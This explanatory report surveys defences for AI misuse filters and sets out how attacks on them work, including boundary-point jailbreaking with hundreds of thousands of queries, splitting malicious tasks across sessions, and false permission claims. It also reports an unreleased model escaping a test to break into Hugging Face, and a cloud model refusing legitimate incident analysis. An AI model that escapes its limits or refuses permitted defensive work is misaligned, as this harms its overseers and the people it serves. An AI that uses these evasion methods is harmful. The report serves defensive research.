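The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

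| System | Computation, relative to the old pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security over the old pair is less certain. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, and there would still be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the version without a probe either, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, using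 automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported for the original system. Their own version of the old pair of filters refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop does not come from the new design. The 0.05 percent includes any harmful requests that the filter rightly refused, so it wrongly refused at most 500 requests in a million. But this filter covers only weapons capable of mass casualties. The much wider margins around Claude Fable 5 caused far more refusals a few months later.

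### Hundreds of thousands of attempts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack defeated filters from Anthropic and OpenAI using only whether the filter flagged each input. The paper reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost roughly $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

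Those counts are far above the seven answers needed to locate a single threshold, and closer to the number Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed against filters with thousands of features. Each query cost less than a tenth of a cent, so expertise was a larger obstacle than money. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

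The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, also reports that the attack sets off a relatively large number of flags while it searches. The institute could continue because OpenAI had exempted its accounts from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would have gotten standard accounts banned. Yes-or-no answers therefore contain enough information to defeat a strong filter, but an ordinary customer might lose access long before collecting enough of them.

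A filter that evaluates each request separately treats the 10,000th block like the first, although the blocks together are strong evidence of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute therefore doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures to this particular attack, but the institute gives no figures for how well they work.

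*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in other tests by the institute, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system they tried.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

If every filter eventually fails, an operator can try to make each failure brief. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a filter can learn from a few successful attacks. They tested six known jailbreak strategies on three language models, each guarded by an input classifier, and gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests.

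The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered versions it had not seen. Another method, which wrote rules for matching suspicious text, did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones. The performance of the strongest defence depended heavily on the number of imitations.

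The altered versions simulated attackers who adapt, but the researchers had chosen them in advance. A real attacker would see what the updated filter blocks and search for something it still misses, so the factor of 15 probably overstates the lasting benefit. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. An operator who has not noticed an attack cannot update the filter against it, as was the case for Facebook during the first eight hours of the phishing campaign it faced.

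Their update rule reset the threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate where it had been. Cunningham and colleagues used a related method for most of their classifiers, choosing thresholds that would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a published collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Attackers cannot loosen a filter set on a fixed collection by flooding it with requests, as they could if it blocked a constant share of live traffic. But an old data set cannot show whether the filter has started to block new kinds of harmless use.

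Filters also need retraining when the model they monitor changes. A probe reads one model's internal numbers, so each new model needs a new probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that training a probe takes fewer labelled examples for larger models. On a test of telling true statements from false ones, the probe for the smallest of seven related models needed 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while the probe for the largest needed 240. If the same holds for jailbreaks, operators of the most capable models can respond to a new attack with less data.

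### Sangfor's self-evolving filter

Ming and colleagues describe a commercial filter at the Chinese security company Sangfor that retrains while in use. One of the two kinds of event that start an update is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security team may learn about from customers, its own tests, research papers or security forums. The team writes a description of the technique and supplies at least 30 examples.

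The other trigger is a kind of harm that the filter has never learned to recognise. Customers usually notice these gaps, as when a bank finds that the filter lets through requests for gambling advice. The system also searches for them itself by measuring how unfamiliar each conversation is. It converts a conversation $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that represents its meaning, finds the set $N(x)$ of the ten most similar training examples, and averages their distances from $x$:

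$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a familiar conversation has a novelty score near 0. To set the threshold, the system scores every training example against the others and takes the 99th percentile. It keeps live conversations that score above the threshold, groups similar ones, and sends a group to the security team once it has 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

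After each update, the system recalculates the novelty threshold from the enlarged training set, so it no longer flags a category it has learned as new. This prevents repeated alarms about the same problem. But a later gap within a familiar category may also raise no alarm, and customers or testers would then have to find it.

Once the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new filter from the original base model, using these examples and all those kept from earlier rounds. The new filter is ready to deploy if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and drops no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If two attempts fail, people take over.

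An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the model needs an extra round of correction. Two of those hours are human work, compared with 40 to 90 for the previous manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

These updates made the filter more accurate, not just stricter. On the gambling test, detection rose from 43 to 99 percent while false positives fell from 18 to 1.5 percent. Much of this improvement probably comes from the harmless half of the training data, which covers the same subjects as the harmful half and so forces the filter to classify requests by what the user wants.

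The 16 hours are counted from when the security team begins to confirm the threat, so they exclude the time before anyone notices it. A campaign with fewer than 30 similar conversations would never trigger the automatic search. Sixteen hours is still much shorter than the two weeks Anthropic took to retrain Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, although Sangfor's filter is a far smaller model with a different task.

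Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation makes the update loop "hard to poison", but none of their tests includes an attacker who tries to game it. Some features of the design should make gaming harder. The training data contains examples modelled on attackers' messages rather than the messages themselves. The matching harmless examples should also weaken the attack that worked on SpamBayes, where correctly labelled attack messages led the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. And a large volume of unusual traffic cannot directly move the novelty threshold, because that depends only on the training set.

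The test for earlier threats looks more vulnerable because it compares each new version only with the one before. A loss of 4 points per update would pass every time and add up to 20 points after five updates. In the published results, F1 on the first threat stayed between 95 and 97 through all six versions, but nobody was trying to make it decline.

### Do attackers need to find the threshold?

Criminals often have easier options than gaming a filter's thresholds. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, left on attackers' computers. The security group Cisco Talos saw no sophisticated encoding or tricks in the logs. Most of the time the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When one model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored version. Another model objected to helping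 someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, but by then the attacker already had the tools.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports from the same research that attackers divided their projects into pieces small enough that no single request looked harmful. This differs from disguising a request that would score 0.80 until it scores 0.69. Each piece's low score may be correct, so finding the threshold would not help the attacker, and lowering it would mostly block harmless programmers. In October 2026 Cisco released a tool for this kind of problem, which Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes as a language for writing rules that detect attacks by AI agents across a series of harmless steps.

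The logs probably underrepresent careful attackers, because they come from people who failed to remove them. They also mostly concern software, where a criminal and a security tester may ask for the same thing. Filters for biological weapons are harder to get past, and Davies puts the time needed at 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Attackers who want help with a closely guarded subject therefore have more reason to study the filter.

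Some organisations could query a model on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions. The aim was distillation (training one model on another's answers), not locating a filter's threshold.

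But the campaign's scale matters for any defence that relies on banning accounts, because an operator cannot assume that each attacker has only one. The campaign averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 660,000 queries would require roughly 1,000 accounts and amount to 4 percent of the campaign's traffic. An attacker searching for a filter's boundary would probably lose accounts much faster, since the filter would flag many of the requests, whereas distillation questions can look like ordinary use.

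### Verified users and withheld models

If users can persuade a model just by claiming to have permission, the operator can ask for proof, as OpenAI does in its Trusted Access programme. This can reduce false positives without giving the same freedom to everyone who claims to be a researcher.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives an example of how strict filters can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with its usual cloud model, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. Verification in advance might have prevented the delay if it loosened both the filter and the model's own refusals.

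Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing, because an attacker who takes one over gets a looser filter and, at least for a while, the trust that goes with it. Where strictness depends on an account's history, an attacker can instead spread suspicious requests over so many accounts that none builds up much of a record. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest that ordinary registration does little to prevent this, so how well either approach works depends on how hard it is to get another account.

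Attackers can also switch to other models. Bianco writes that after companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they could run themselves, and that several capable models now refuse far less than the leading American ones. For tasks those models can do, even a perfect filter on Claude or ChatGPT would mainly push attackers to use them instead. A filter matters most when the model it protects can do harm that freely available models cannot.

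In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. During the pause, the public cannot probe the filters around those models, and Anthropic cannot use public attacks to improve them. Attackers and Anthropic can still learn from the models already on the market, and what attackers find there may work against the next filters if Anthropic builds them the same way.

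## Which defences reduce the leak, and what do they cost?

Suppose the example filter picks a new threshold at random between 0.65 and 0.75 for every request. An attacker can't find the exact threshold because it changes each time. But a request that scores 0.70 now passes half the time, so an attacker who sends it three times has an 87.5 percent chance of getting it through at least once.

With the random threshold, an attacker can also estimate a request's score by resending it and counting how often it passes. A request scoring 0.71 passes 40 percent of the time and one scoring 0.74 only 10 percent, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.70 always blocks both. About a hundred attempts are usually enough to estimate the score to within 0.01. Scores are far more useful to an attacker than verdicts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 verdicts to copy a classifier, but only 65 scores.

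Even without retries, a random threshold may be no better than a fixed one. Suppose harmful requests score evenly between 0.70 and 0.85 before attackers disguise them, and 4 percent of harmless requests score evenly between 0.55 and 0.70. A fixed threshold of 0.625 blocks 3 percent of harmless requests and lets through half of the harmful ones after the best disguise. A threshold redrawn at random between 0.55 and 0.70 for each attempt gives the same two figures. If attackers can try each request three times, however, the random threshold lets through three quarters of the harmful requests, while the fixed one still lets through half.

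The operator therefore has to limit retries or make the draws repeatable. If the draw depends on the text, resending the same request always gives the same answer, but a reworded request may get a new draw. If it depends on the account, rewording doesn't help, and one attacker's findings don't help another much. But an attacker can still locate an account's threshold with seven answers, and someone with nine accounts can use the most lenient, whose threshold will average about 0.74. An honest user who draws 0.65 also gets a stricter filter than everyone else for no reason.

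### Randomness that removes the reason to cheat

Randomness can help more when the operator announces it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the applicants have a feature value of 2 and deserve to pass, while the rest have a 1 and don't. Faking a 2 uses up half the benefit of passing. If the rule accepts only 2s, everyone presents a 2, so it judges half of them correctly, and no other fixed rule does better.

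Now suppose the rule accepts every 2 and half of the 1s. Faking a 2 raises an applicant's chance of passing by one half, which is exactly what it costs, so nobody bothers. The rule is then right 75 percent of the time. In general, nobody has a reason to change from $x$ to $x'$ if

$$f(x') - f(x) \le c(x,x'),$$

where $f$ is the chance of passing and $c$ is the cost of the change as a share of what passing is worth. Braverman and Garg proved that, for a broad class of costs, a rule of this kind is the most efficient one possible. They define efficiency as accuracy minus what deserving people spend on changing their features.

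Most honest users of a safety filter put no effort into disguise, so they have little effort to save. The rule also works by letting some undeserving people through, which is much worse if they can try again. With three attempts each, 87.5 percent of the 1s would pass, and accuracy would fall to about 56 percent.

A random rule also works only if people trust the operator to keep to it. Once everyone presents their true features, the operator can do better by quietly accepting only the 2s, and people who expect that will start faking again. Braverman and Garg proved that any random rule that beats the best fixed one is unstable in this way. They add that the law may require the same outcome for identical applicants. They prefer to add noise to the features the classifier receives, since an operator cannot easily undo that. In some of their examples, the noise made a fixed classifier more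 accurate and fairer to groups that differ in how hard it is for them to game it.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) added randomness to the game that Brückner and colleagues had used for spam, in which the filter and the attacker move simultaneously. Each side chooses a probability distribution, from which the defender draws filter weights and the attacker draws altered messages. The researchers tested the resulting linear filter on the TREC 2007 emails and on about 12,000 PDF files, half of them malware. They set every filter to block 1 percent of harmless items, then let a simulated attacker change more and more features.

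All the spam filters did about equally well without an attack. Under attack, the randomised method and an older method, designed for the worst possible change to a limited number of features, held up better than an ordinary filter, but the game without randomness did not. On the PDF files, the randomised and older methods were much more robust than the others but caught slightly less malware when nobody was attacking.

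The two robust methods spread their weights more evenly over the features, so the attacker had to change more features. An operator could get the same benefit from a filter that makes no random choices once in use. These results do not show that randomness hides anything, because the simulated attacker knew the filter perfectly.

In 2023, Ahmadi and colleagues left open whether random choices help a decision-maker who learns from one applicant after another. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, show that the help is temporary. Let $T$ be the number of applicants, $d$ the difficulty of the rule and $k$ the largest number of other versions any application can turn into. Even if some rule in the set makes no mistakes, every method, random or not, makes at least on the order of

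$$\min\{\sqrt{Td},\; dk\}$$

mistakes in the worst case. Methods without randomness already come close to $dk$, so randomness can improve much on them only while $T$ is below about $dk^2$. With $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, that is 4,000 applicants, which a large platform's filter would process within seconds.

Their method for a finite set of rules also accepts everyone in randomly chosen rounds, which would hardly be acceptable in a safety filter. It does this so that applicants have no reason to change their features and the learner sees the true ones. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, this happens in about 3 percent of rounds. Hutton and colleagues also let each applicant see the drawn rule before responding. They cite earlier work showing that if the draw stays hidden, as with the random threshold above, mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants.

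### Fewer and noisier answers

An operator can instead give attackers less to learn from by sending borderline requests for review or by hiding the outcome, as Facebook did with suspected phishers. The best-developed theory of how much an attacker can learn from many answers comes from statistics, where the "attacker" is often an analyst who tests too many ideas on the same data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on 10,000 records, each with 10,000 random features and a label unrelated to them. An analyst checked which features seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a second set, the holdout, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It appeared to be 63 percent accurate on the holdout, although no classifier could really do better than 50 percent.

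Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. If the result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout, the program only confirms the match. Otherwise, it gives a noisy correction, and it can give only a limited number of these. In the same experiment, this prevented the false result.

Machine learning competitions have a similar problem, since contestants can submit many entries and watch their scores. In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), a contestant with no real model raised their score from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces the Ladder, a leaderboard that updates a contestant's displayed score only when a new entry beats their previous best by a set margin.

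With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas Blum and Hardt's bound for the Ladder is on the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies $\sqrt{k/n}$ by ten and the Ladder's bound by only about 1.2. The Ladder's bound grows slowly because most submissions just get back the score already displayed. If the margin is 0.1, that score can change only about ten times, and everything revealed by 1,000 submissions fits in fewer than 190 bits. Honest contestants lose little. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed.

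A filter could copy this idea by closing an account after a set number of blocks. Without a limit, an attacker needs seven requests to find which of 100 equal ranges contains the threshold. If the account is allowed only one block, the attacker needs up to 99, because they have to start at the lowest range and move up one at a time. But with two blocks they need 14, and with three they need nine. So for a single threshold, the limit matters only if it is too strict for most honest users.

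Capping the number of blocks per account matters more when the filter weighs many features. If an account can receive at most ten blocks, 10,000 verdicts carry at most about 111 bits of information. Reconstructing a linear filter with 64 features to within 1 percent takes roughly 430 bits, so the attacker would need at least four accounts. Getting past the filter without reconstructing it may take fewer. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of an honest user's requests, that user would reach the tenth block after about 1,000 requests. The operator could reset the count each month, but this would also help patient attackers.

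### What noise protects

The sparse vector technique, another method from the same theory, adds noise to a comparison with a threshold. An analyst asks a series of questions about a database, such as how many people in it have a certain disease, and learns only whether each count exceeds the threshold. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) explains the basic version. The program adds random noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to every count. It answers "below" until a noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, then answers "above" and stops.

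This gives a guarantee called differential privacy. For any two databases $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $F$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S)\in F] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')\in F],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the program and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The guarantee holds however many "below" answers the program gives. To get several "above" answers, the analyst restarts it, and only these restarts use up privacy. Ignoring constants, answering a million questions one by one needs a database of about 1,000 records, but if only 100 answers are "above", about 140 are enough.

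The analogy with a safety filter fails here because the noise hides individual records, not the threshold, which the analyst may already know. The noise is also tolerable only because the counts are large. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise added to each count averages 40 people, a trivial error in a count of 50,000. A filter scores one request at a time, so noise large enough to hide the threshold also causes wrong verdicts. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) similarly argues that noise during training can protect single records, but a classifier that still works must reveal what it learned from them as a whole.

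Adding noise to a safety filter's output is a better defence when the secret is in the filter's training data. An attacker may want to find out whether a particular text was used to train it. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that this is easiest for texts where the classifier has the least confidence in the correct label. Output noise is one of the defences the paper tests, and it involves a trade-off between protection and accuracy.

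Some researchers have nevertheless used noise to hide the boundary. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a defence that reverses some verdicts close to the boundary. In one experiment, it reversed almost half of them. If the example filter reversed verdicts at that rate for scores from 0.55 to 0.85, it would block nearly 2,000 more harmless requests out of 100,000 and let through almost half of the harmful requests that score just over 0.70.

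That is a lot to give up for a defence that persistent attackers can overcome. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that attackers who sent many queries could still reconstruct close to 90 percent of a model protected this way. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the defence also fails against a later attack unless the system stores its answers and repeats them, which is the same remedy as tying a random threshold to the text.

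### Looking for patterns across requests

Batch-level monitoring, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends, compares many requests instead of judging each one alone. The operator might look for nearly identical requests, scores that cluster just below the threshold, or accounts with too many blocked requests.

Honest users also show each of these signs. If each honest request has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, an honest user has about a 1 in 300 chance of five or more blocks in 100 requests. Among a million honest accounts, that is more than 3,000 false alarms. The true number would probably be higher, because false positives cluster. A toxicologist whose question is blocked is likely to reword it, as an attacker would, and to ask similar questions later.

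Another approach is to estimate how much each customer has learned. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism* (2020) describes an earlier system that continually checked a customer's queries and the answers against a simpler copy of the model, to estimate how close the customer was to reconstructing the original. The paper argues that the simpler copy, a decision tree, is a poor stand-in for a complex model. The system also relied on honest queries resembling the training data, but traffic to a public AI model changes too much for that. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), the 2020 paper's own proposal combines noise near the boundary with monitoring.

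Attackers can weaken all of these defences by splitting their queries over many accounts. Suppose a monitor reacts when an account sends more than 20 similar requests in a day. Someone who needs only seven answers to find a threshold would never trigger it. An attack with 660,000 queries, like the institute's, would need 1,000 accounts for 33 days to stay within that limit. That is difficult but possible for a group like the one Anthropic accused of using 24,000 accounts.

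Zheng calculated that with $M$ accounts, the bound on the Ladder's error grows like $(M\log k/n)^{1/3}$, so using eight accounts instead of one doubles it. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission gets the same information as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt assumed one account per competitor in the simplest version because most competitions forbid more.

The operator can respond by comparing requests from different accounts, but this reduces privacy for all users. To detect a 33-day search, the operator has to keep 33 days of requests, or at least their fingerprints. The operator can use fingerprints to find similar texts without storing them in readable form, but anyone who holds the fingerprints can still check whether a user sent a particular text. Linking one attacker's accounts may also require payment details, internet addresses or proof of identity.

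Kaplan and colleagues offer a way to limit this error. Their method finds items that many users have at the same time, even as each user's item keeps changing, without exposing any one user. An operator could use such a method to look each day for a request that many accounts have sent. Running a separate private count every day for a year would make the error about 19 times as large as on a single day. With their method, the error depends on how often any one user has the same item as many others. If that happens at most four times a year, the error only doubles, ignoring constants and logarithms.

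But the method finds only exact matches, so attackers who reword each request would escape it unless the operator first grouped similar texts. Noise strong enough to hide whether one honest person sent a request will also hide an attacker who uses only a few accounts.

### Making attempts expensive

Audits and penalties leave the information in the filter's answers alone and make it costly to collect. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a lender who can check what applicants claim. Let $p$ be the chance of catching a false claim, $\Delta$ the difference for the applicant between being accepted and being caught, and $D$ what the applicant saves by cheating. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

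$$p\Delta \ge D.$$

In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, exaggerate their income at a cost of 0.3, or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. The penalty for a detected lie is $\Delta = 2$. If either lie has a 5 percent chance of detection, the applicant lies about assets, at an expected cost of 0.3. If the chance is 40 percent, both lies have an expected cost of at least 1, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

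Checking assets 20 percent of the time and income 15 percent would have been enough. If the lender checked only assets more often, the applicant would lie about income instead. An operator faces the same difficulty when attackers have several disguises, because checking for one achieves little while another remains easy to use. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that dividing a fixed amount of checking among many overlapping routes is NP-hard.

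Penalties work best against long searches. The UK AI Security Institute spent about $330 on its 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter. If an attacker had lost a $1 account once every 1,000 queries on average, the expected cost would have risen to about $990. The same penalty would add less than a cent for someone who needs only seven answers.

Honest users can lose their accounts too. Suppose the operator wrongly closes an account after one harmless request in 10,000. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a month would have almost a 10 percent chance of losing their account each month. If the operator checked only requests that score from 0.55 to 0.70, that chance would drop to about 0.4 percent, but attackers could then avoid penalties by probing outside that range.

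Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that more auditing deters cheats only until cheating stops being worthwhile. Beyond that point, extra audits only harm honest people. A company that does not bear this harm prefers rare audits with severe penalties, because audits cost money. Someone who also counts the harm to the wrongly accused would choose more audits and milder penalties. So an AI company that closes accounts without much review may be saving money in a way that harms its honest users.

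A uniform rate of checking also deters only people with enough to lose from being caught. A security company that relies on its account has a lot to lose, while a criminal with a stolen one may lose almost nothing, so the penalty may deter the company more than the criminal. The model also assumes that applicants know the rate of checking. If they underestimate it, audits deter fewer of them, which is a reason to publicise enforcement even when the threshold stays secret.

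Two further assumptions fit lending better than safety filters. The first is that a reviewer can verify what they are told, as a lender can check an income against a payslip. A reviewer of a suspicious request cannot check what its sender intends. The second is that someone who stops lying can earn the credential instead, as a loan applicant can. An attacker has no honest way to get a harmful request accepted, so an effective penalty drives them away, perhaps to a model with a weaker filter.

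### Screening in stages

An operator can also make people earn access gradually. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of levels with harder tests and bigger rewards. After each test, a person moves up, moves down or stays, depending on $\eta$, the estimated probability that they are qualified for the level. They stay if the classifier abstains, which it does with probability $4\eta(1-\eta)$. Nobody moves at $\eta = 0.5$, while at $\eta = 0.9$ about 58 percent move up, 6 percent move down and 36 percent stay.

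People can raise their scores by improving, which takes more effort per point, or by cheating, which takes less but has no lasting benefit. Suppose a level requires a score of 10, each point takes 2 units of effort to gain by improving and 1 by cheating, and people lose a tenth of their real ability each round. Someone who starts from zero and improves needs 20 units in the first round and 2 in each later round. Someone who starts from zero and cheats needs 10 every round, so from the third round on, improving has taken less effort in total. Huang and colleagues show how to space the tests so that people who never cheat do better in the long run than people who never improve.

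Access programmes for AI models could use the same structure. A new account would start with a threshold of 0.55 and, after passing further checks, reach 0.70, or 0.85 for a verified laboratory. An attacker would have to keep pretending to be legitimate at each stage before learning anything about the loosest threshold. But a good record lasts, unlike cheating in the model. An attacker who has sent harmless requests for three months can then use the account for a single serious attack or sell it. Honest newcomers also have to wait just as long.

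The defences compare as follows.

| Defence | What it takes from the attacker | Attacker it hinders most | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random threshold for every request | The exact threshold, though retries reveal scores | Hardly anyone, unless retries are limited | Borderline requests pass or fail by chance |
| Random threshold tied to the account | Knowledge gained from other accounts | Gaming attackers who share their findings | Some users have a stricter filter for no reason |
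| Random threshold tied to the text | The benefit of resending a request | Attackers who do not reword their requests | Similar requests may get different verdicts |
| Wrong verdicts near the boundary | Reliable answers to borderline requests | Learning attackers with few queries | Many more false positives |
| Limit on blocks per account | Most of the information in a long search | Learning attackers facing many features | Frequent users of sensitive subjects may lose access |
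| Batch-level monitoring | The chance to collect related answers unnoticed | Learning attackers with few accounts | Less privacy, and false alarms |
| Audits and penalties | Money and accounts, but no information | Attackers with something to lose | Wrongful sanctions |
| Screening in stages | Early access to looser thresholds | Attackers who rely on new accounts | Delays and identity checks |
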